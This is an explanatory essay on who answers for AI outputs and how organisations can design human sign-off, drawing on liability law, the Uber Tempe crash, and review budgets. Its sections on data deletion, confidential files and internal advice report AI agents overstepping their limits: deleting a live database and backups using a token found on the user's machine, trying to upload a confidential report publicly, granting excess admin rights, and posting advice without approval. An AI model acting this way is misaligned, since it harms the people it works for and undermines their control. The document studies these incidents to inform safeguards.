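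An organisation remains responsible for an AI system's outputs even when it assigns someone to review them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 of an agent's proposals a day and wrongly approved account freezes. Under the GDPR, the organisation stays accountable for how it handles personal data, whatever the reviewer approved. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work. Air Canada failed to shift responsibility to its chatbot, and a company should not be able to shift it to a clerk who has ten seconds per file.

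### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can protect a technology's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects its passengers in a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and now they had to fly this one by hand. One pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots, even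 though Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and experts had spent months investigating the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

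Sign-off could create more such cases. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to catch its mistakes. Whether that is unfair depends on what she could have done. If she had the patient's allergy record on her screen and five minutes to read it, she deserves some of the blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

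On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her role was monitoring rather than sign-off, but the case shows what can happen to a person assigned to catch a machine's errors.

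Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. Vasquez looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that she was streaming a video on her phone, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone.

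Uber had made the crash much more likely. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and discarded her earlier path each time. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. According to Fortune (2018), the NTSB's preliminary report noted that Uber relied on the driver to intervene but hadn't designed the system to alert her.

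About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, but it named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because the NTSB's report describes how 72 routine trips around the test route would wear down anyone's vigilance.

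In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The next year, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

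Elish's concept only partly fits. Vasquez had enough control to save Herzberg's life, and she chose to look at a phone, so some of the blame was hers. But she didn't decide to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or to remove the second operator, and nobody who made those decisions faced charges. Before sending her out alone, Uber could have installed the camera system it added after the crash, which chimes when a driver looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor.

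### Where an AI system's share of the blame goes

An experiment with mock jurors suggests that people don't automatically hold a company responsible for its AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to judge accidents involving generative AI. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the system itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally bear fault.

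About 36% of participants had given the AI system some of the blame in at least one case. They had done so in 97 judgments, and in 71 of these (73%) they then moved at least some of that blame to the user or the victim. Often everyone's share only rose in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user's or the victim's share rose by more than that. For example, one participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. The second time, with no blame on the AI system, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's went down to 30% even though the AI system was its own.

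None of the cases involved a reviewer, and the participants didn't deliberate as a real jury would. But a reviewer is in roughly the same position as the user was, close to the harm and easy to identify.

Limiting what a reviewer can do may not shift responsibility to the people who set the limits. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI system left them six, four, two or one possible action in each emergency. Participants held the AI system and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six. A reviewer with one option isn't deciding anything, so an organisation shouldn't count her approval as sign-off.

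### Bauer's model of penalties

A company can also accept responsibility by contract. Bauer modelled this in September 2026 for firms that sell AI-assisted work, such as audits. Clients can't tell from an audit whether a capable person reviewed it. The firm, rather than the reviewer, would promise to pay a penalty if the work fails. This could reassure clients because a firm with a good reviewer would have to pay far less often than one with a token reviewer.

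It has to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't prove every failure. If a failure costs v and the client can prove it with probability θ, a penalty L compensates her on average only if

θ × L ≥ v

Suppose a failed audit costs a client €100,000. She could normally prove 80% of failures, but she checks the work with an AI model similar to the auditor's and so misses 40% of those. She can then prove only 48% of failures, so the penalty must be at least about €208,000, or 2.1 times the loss, for the average penalty per failure to match the loss. The audit firm must also be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

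American courts generally enforce no more than the actual or expected loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts can enforce more, if the agreed sum isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping a capable human reviewer could be such an interest, but that a court would recognise it only where the penalty the market expects is large enough to distinguish good firms from bad ones. In that case the court would enforce the maximum, and otherwise only the actual loss.

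The law then depends partly on what people expect of it. If m is the multiple of the loss that firms expect courts to enforce, the next value in Bauer's English example is

1 + 3 × F(m)

where F(m) is the share of cases in which a penalty of m times the loss would be large enough. Expecting 2.5 leads to 3.3 and then to the maximum of 4. Expecting 1.5 leads to 1.03 and then to 1, which is too low to show that anyone's oversight is real. The dividing line is about 1.77. If insurers withdrew cover for AI errors, so that firms could pay less than 1.77 times the loss, the multiple could fall to 1 and stay there even after cover returned.

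The model depends on a legal interest that no court has yet recognised, as Bauer acknowledges. He chose the model's values to fit legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data, and the maximum of 4 comes from a dispute over a default interest rate. He also runs a compliance firm. A proof checker has verified part of the mathematics but can't verify how judges will behave. Firms may be able to avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty.

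A large promise also doesn't necessarily show that a firm has human oversight, because a firm whose AI system rarely fails could afford to make the same promise without employing a reviewer.

### The new Product Liability Directive

For some harms, the maker of an AI system will be liable regardless of who signed off on its output. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the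 causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a defective program suggests ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse approves it. The maker can owe the patient full compensation, because another person's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes the victim. National law decides whether the maker can recover some of the money from the hospital.

Under the directive, whether a program is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The maker's instruction that a nurse check every dose would therefore be a weak defence if the maker knew that nurses approve nearly every suggestion within seconds. Evidence about how often reviewers catch errors could matter in court for this reason.

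The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a rejected job applicant or a company that pays a fake invoice can't use it to claim. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves most such claims to national law.

### Whether personal liability makes reviewers careful

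People tend to check more carefully if they will be penalised for a mistake. An engineer who could lose her licence has a strong reason to redo the calculation before she seals the drawings. Liability also gives a signer a good argument against an impossible workload, since she can tell her manager that she won't risk her career by signing 400 files a day.

But a signer can also protect herself by refusing to sign off. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), one participant said judges may avoid AI tools because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election. Doctors have a similar incentive, because liability law tends to favour following standard practice over an AI system's recommendation. A doctor who rejects an unusual but correct recommendation may harm her patient and still be safe from a lawsuit.

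Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the signer also answers for wrong refusals. The building firm whose wrong quotes cost $2,500 each after recoveries also loses $200 whenever a reviewer rejects a good one. If a quote has a 2% chance of being wrong, approving it costs the firm $50 on average and refusing it costs $196, so the reviewer should approve it. She should refuse only when the chance of an error exceeds 7.4%. But if the firm makes her pay only for wrong approvals, she does best to refuse everything. If she answered for both at their true cost, her interests would match the firm's.

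Few employees could afford to pay for either, and liability can't help a reviewer catch an error she has no means of detecting. It makes more sense for the organisation to pay for the harm and for the signer to answer for her own conduct. An employer can fairly discipline a reviewer who approved a dismissal without opening the file. If she opened it, checked the evidence and was deceived by a convincing forgery, punishing her would only teach her colleagues to refuse sign-off more often. If she had reported that she had 20 seconds per file, whoever ignored that report should answer for the result.

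## Outputs that fall in several categories or in none

Who should sign, and whether anyone can, depends on the output. The table compares typical outputs in the five categories.

| | Decisions about people | Published content | Customer reliance | Financial transactions | Safety matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical severity | From a lost bonus to a lost home | Small for each reader | The cost of a purchase, or more for professional advice | The amount paid | Injury or death |
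| Can anyone undo it? | Often on paper, but back pay doesn't reverse an eviction | The page, but not what people have read | Often, if the company honours its promise | Card payments usually, instant transfers seldom | Rarely |
| Reach of one error | One person, or everyone if the rule is wrong | Every reader | One customer, or all who ask the same question | One payment, or thousands if a program repeats it | One patient, or everyone in a building |
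| Time available | Usually days | Hours, except for urgent warnings | Seconds in chat, days for a report | Days for an invoice, milliseconds for a trade | Weeks for a design, a second or two for braking |
| Who would notice | The person refused, but seldom the person approved | A few readers | Often nobody until the customer has acted | Whoever gets too little | Often nobody before the accident |
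| Oversight that fits | Sign-off on severe refusals, appeal for the rest | Sign-off if errors could hurt readers, otherwise a label and corrections | Approved answers in chat, sign-off on professional work | Limits in software, sign-off above them | Sign-off if there is time, otherwise system approval |

Two outputs in the same category can differ more than two in different categories. A consultant's report and a chatbot's answer are both outputs that customers rely on, but the report has more in common with a newspaper article, which is published content.

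### Outputs in more than one category

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot promises a customer a £180 refund for a late delivery and then pays it. The promise falls under customer reliance and the payment under financial transactions. If a finance clerk must approve every refund above £100, she sees this one only after the customer has read the promise. She can still refuse the payment, but then the shop breaks its promise and may lose in court.

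The requirements for customer reliance should take priority here, because the promise takes effect first. The chatbot shouldn't be able to promise more than it can pay. If the limits on promises and payments were both £100, it would tell this customer that a colleague will decide by tomorrow, and the clerk could still approve or refuse the refund. The requirements for financial transactions still apply to smaller refunds, so software should stop the chatbot from paying the same one twice. Refusing a refund is a decision about a person, but for £180 an appeal is enough.

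A public page of dosing advice is both published content and a safety matter. If a pharmacy chain has an AI system write a web page on how much liquid paracetamol to give a baby, the EU's rules for published text would let the chain post it unreviewed with a label. But if the page gave the dose as 7.5 ml instead of 2.5 ml, and one in 200 of the 20,000 parents who read it followed it, 100 babies would get three times the right dose. Safety should therefore take priority, and a pharmacist rather than a general editor has to check every dose before the page goes up. The chain should also treat the page as published content, so a translation or a shorter version for phones needs its own check.

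Sometimes an output falls into two categories whose requirements conflict. Suppose that late on a Friday, a bank's system detects what looks like a thief emptying a family's only account. The system has to block the account at once to protect the money, but a person should approve the block first in case it is a mistake. The bank can mostly meet both requirements by letting the system stop large transfers for two hours on its own, while small card payments still go through. Only a person may extend the block, so someone must be on duty on Friday night.

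When an output falls in several categories, an organisation can usually decide how to handle sign-off by asking which effect comes first and which would do the worst permanent harm. Someone qualified to judge the worst harm has to sign off before the first effect that would bind the organisation. The requirements of the other categories also apply, unless they conflict.

### Deleting data and releasing code

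Several serious kinds of output fit none of the five categories. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was supposed to do routine work in a test environment. It had a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it guessed held only test data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups on the same volume.

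Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions that a program requested directly had no such window. Railway's main fix was to add the same 48-hour window to those deletions.

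That was probably a better choice than an approval step. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve it might have guessed wrong too, unless the approval screen showed that the volume held a live database. But an undo period protects data only if someone notices the loss before the period ends. A rental firm notices within minutes that its bookings have gone, but an archive of old contracts may go unopened for a year, so deleting it needs sign-off or a much longer undo period. The undo also has to exist before the agent starts work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

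Releasing code is harder to classify, because the harm depends on what the code runs. A fault in the staff lunch menu matters much less than one in a checkout page. After outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says that only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting about them.

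Outsiders can't settle who is right, but even if Amazon's account is correct, the reported rule would have been a poor one. In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A rule about AI-assisted code might not have applied to what the engineer did next, whereas a rule based on what would break if the change failed would have applied regardless of who or what wrote the code. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has adopted something closer to the second kind of rule. Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a separate incident, which it blames on badly configured access controls.

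### Confidential files and security settings

Disclosing a confidential file is nearly the opposite of publishing, since the organisation never wanted an audience for it. Anthropic describes an incident at the company in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. Otherwise, Anthropic could have taken the report down but not recovered any copies that strangers had made.

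Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to do it has to run the command herself or leave the automatic mode. This is stricter than requiring sign-off, and it makes sense where legitimate cases are rare, because a person who has already approved fifty requests that day may approve another without checking it.

A change to security settings may do no visible harm for months. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The new account would have worked as expected, so its user would have had no reason to complain, but an attacker who stole the password could have used all the extra permissions. A program can compare the access someone requested with the access the agent is about to grant, and a person needs to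 review the change only when the two differ.

Permission systems for coding agents use a different list. Anthropic's check is for actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", and those criteria cover most of these cases.

### Internal advice and summaries

That list would not cover internal advice, which can do damage even if the AI system changes nothing itself. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information reports that the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the colleague followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of company data for more than two hours to engineers who did not have permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had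 mishandled user data.

The forum answer involved no financial transaction and no decision about a person. Someone had to act on it before any harm occurred, but they had asked the question because they didn't know the answer, so they were badly placed to spot a wrong one. Requiring approval for every forum post would be excessive. It would have been better to require sign-off on the change in access, ideally from whoever was responsible for the data.

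Summaries cause a similar problem for decisions about people. Suppose an AI system condenses a 40-page disciplinary file to one page and leaves out a doctor's letter. A manager who reads only that page and approves a dismissal has signed off the decision, but in practice the summary determined the outcome. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the US government's personnel office, tells agencies to ask what actually supplies the justification for a decision. If officials ratify the AI system's output without reviewing the record behind it, the output is a principal basis for the decision, whatever the procedure is called.

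The summary doesn't need its own sign-off if the manager reads the file, because she then uses the summary only to find things. Each statement in it should cite a page. If she won't have time to read the file, someone else has to check the summary against it, which takes about as long as reading the file.

An AI system can also fail by producing no output. OMB, the White House budget office, warned agencies in 2025 that AI carries risks even when it "silently declines to take an action". If a system is meant to flag job offers with missing documents and misses one, reviewers have nothing to approve. Kupor therefore says that the absence of a flag can't replace an official's required certification. Where no certification is required, the only way to find these errors is to read a sample of the cases in which the system did nothing.

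### Small rankings that add up

Some outputs are trivial individually, but their effects add up. Suppose a delivery company's system ranks couriers for each job, and a fault places one of them slightly too low, so she loses about 60p on each of ten jobs a day. No single ranking is worth a minute of a reviewer's time, but over 250 working days she loses about £1,500.

The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they don't exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Gowling WLG, another law firm, concludes that a company can't avoid those rules by splitting a system into modules. But these points concern cases where several outputs feed one decision, while the courier is subject to 2,500 small decisions made by one system.

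The company should review the total, just as it would cap an agent's total spending. A program could compare each courier's monthly earnings with those of others who worked similar hours in the same area, and a manager could investigate the largest gaps. She would be signing off the ranking method for another month, which is system approval. Couriers' complaints would be a second safeguard.

### Lists and tests

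An organisation could respond to all these gaps by making its list longer. A new employee can apply a list on her first day, two managers will usually reach the same answer, and an auditor can check whether it was followed without knowing what anyone was thinking. But if the list includes "financial transactions", a reviewer has to approve even a £3 refund, and if it stops at five categories, an agent can delete the customer database without sign-off.

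Tests such as severity and reversibility fit individual outputs better than categories do, but the person applying them often wants a particular answer. A product manager whose launch depends on fast approvals can easily persuade herself that an error would be minor and easy to fix, and although she may be right, nobody can tell from her answer.

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses but exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers can declare their own systems exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this freedom somewhat. For example, a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes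 them. The Commission must also review the list every year and can add uses to it. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there is no record of how honestly providers use the exemption.

According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the draft guidelines don't let a provider take a system off the list by adding human review, because the review can't change the system's purpose. But the provider may use the review as evidence that the system performs only a preparatory task.

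OMB's 2025 memorandum to federal agencies lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be "high-impact", including patient treatment, benefits, hiring and the movement of vehicles. Whether a use is ultimately high-impact depends on whether the AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Uses that aren't on the list can also meet this definition. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet it has to say so in writing. The agency's chief AI officer can overrule that official, and the agency must generally publish a summary of each exception.

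Like the EU, OMB says that human oversight alone doesn't determine how an AI use is classified. But Kupor's guidance on hiring comes close to making it decisive. He argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches her own conclusion, the AI output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision, so the use isn't high-impact. This can apply even to a system that scores and ranks applicants, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

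The logic is sound if the review really happens. But an agency with a high-impact system has to test it before use, assess its effects and monitor it for harm, and the agency escapes these duties if it describes its officials as independent reviewers. It can therefore use a claim about human review to avoid some of the work that might show whether the claim is true. Kupor's memorandum also gives agencies another reason to make the claim, because it begins by warning that they may be losing efficiency by not adopting AI. His model form for an exception does commit the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as described, but this safeguard works only if someone runs them.

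A list with a test for exceptions is still the best arrangement for most organisations, if the exceptions rest on facts that an outsider can check. "Refunds under £20 to the card used for the purchase" is a good exception, because a program can enforce it and an auditor can count the breaches. "Low-risk refunds" and "refunds that staff review carefully" are bad ones. Each exception should be granted in writing, with an expiry date, by someone who doesn't gain from faster approvals. Adding an output to the list should be much easier, so that any employee who sees a danger can have the output held until someone investigates.

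Exceptions can multiply until almost nothing needs approval. That may be fine if, for example, 95% of a shop's refunds are trivial. The shop can check this by sampling the refunds that went out under exceptions. If it finds costly errors, the exceptions are too broad.

### How to spend 900 minutes of review

Even a well-chosen list may require more review than an organisation can do. Suppose a company has three reviewers who can each spend five hours a day on this work, for a total of 900 minutes a day.

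| Output | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rejections | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Articles | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Payments | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Safety instructions | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Chat answers | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Reviewing everything would take 2,850 minutes, more than three times what the company has. The rejections, articles, payments and safety instructions take 850 minutes. That leaves 50 minutes for chat, enough to read 50 answers, or 2.5% of the day's total. If 2% of the answers are wrong, customers get 40 wrong answers a day, and the reviewers find one of them after the customer has read it.

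If the company halved the time for each rejection, it could read 250 chat answers instead of 50 and find about five of the 40 wrong ones. But 40 job applicants a day would then get half the attention. This is a bad choice, because the company can protect chat customers with less staff time by limiting what the chatbot may promise. The chatbot would give approved answers on prices, refunds and deadlines and pass everything else to a person. These limits would apply to all 2,000 answers, and the company could spend the 50 minutes checking that they work.

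The budget doesn't include time for outputs that fall outside the five categories. Two code releases at 20 minutes each and one large deletion at 10 minutes would use up the time for reading chat answers. The company could recover some time by making an exception for repeat payments. If 30 of the 60 payments go to the same supplier, at the same account and for the same amount as last month, a program can check them. That frees 90 minutes, enough to read 4.5% of the chat answers.

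On a day with 15 extra rejections, the company is over its limit whatever it does about chat. It should hold some of the rejections until the next day, since an applicant loses little by hearing a day later. If this happens every week, the company needs another reviewer.

A recruiter with a free hour also can't approve a safety instruction, so if the only qualified engineer is ill, both safety instructions have to wait. The sixtieth payment will probably get less attention than the first, judging by how the refusal rate fell among Anthropic's testers. Splitting the payments into several short sessions might help.

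### A procedure for a new output

The steps below use the example of a letting agency that wants an AI system to handle tenants' repair requests.

1. **List every output and when it takes effect.** The system advises tenants, books contractors, pays their bills and decides which requests can wait. The agency could easily overlook the last of these, because nothing visible happens when a request waits.

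2. **Check the law.** If a law requires a person to approve one of these outputs, or reserves it for someone with a licence, none of the later steps can remove that requirement.

3. **Compare each output with the list.** The list should contain the five categories and the additions: deleting data, releasing code, disclosing files, changing access, informing a later decision, and small effects that add up. Advice about a smell of gas is a safety matter that tenants also rely on. Bookings and bills are financial transactions. Telling one tenant to wait is a decision about a person.

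4. **Apply the tests to exceptions and to anything not on the list.** The agency might exempt bookings under £150 with contractors it already uses, if it can cancel them free of charge until the next morning. Someone outside the project should approve the exception and set a date for it to end.

5. **Look for a control that works better than sign-off.** A program can block any bill that exceeds its booking. For a smell of gas, the system should give one approved answer at once, which tells the tenant to leave and call the emergency line.

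6. **Require sign-off for the serious outputs that remain, if there is time.** A person should read any request about heating, water or electricity before the system tells the tenant to wait. Where there is no time, the agency has to set limits in advance and monitor the system. If it can't find limits that are safe enough, a person should do the job instead.

7. **Add up the minutes.** Thirty such requests a day at four minutes each take two hours. If the staff have only 90 minutes, the agency should find more time or give the system fewer tasks. It should not plan on three minutes each.

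8. **Name the signer and the evidence she has to open.** She should look at the tenant's own message and photographs. The system's summary might say "radiator not working" and leave out that there is a newborn in the flat.

9. **Test the arrangement before launch and keep testing it.** The agency can plant errors in the queue and count how many she stops. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If she approves everything within five seconds, the agency should go back to step 5. If the system gets a new tool or a new task, it should start again from step 1.
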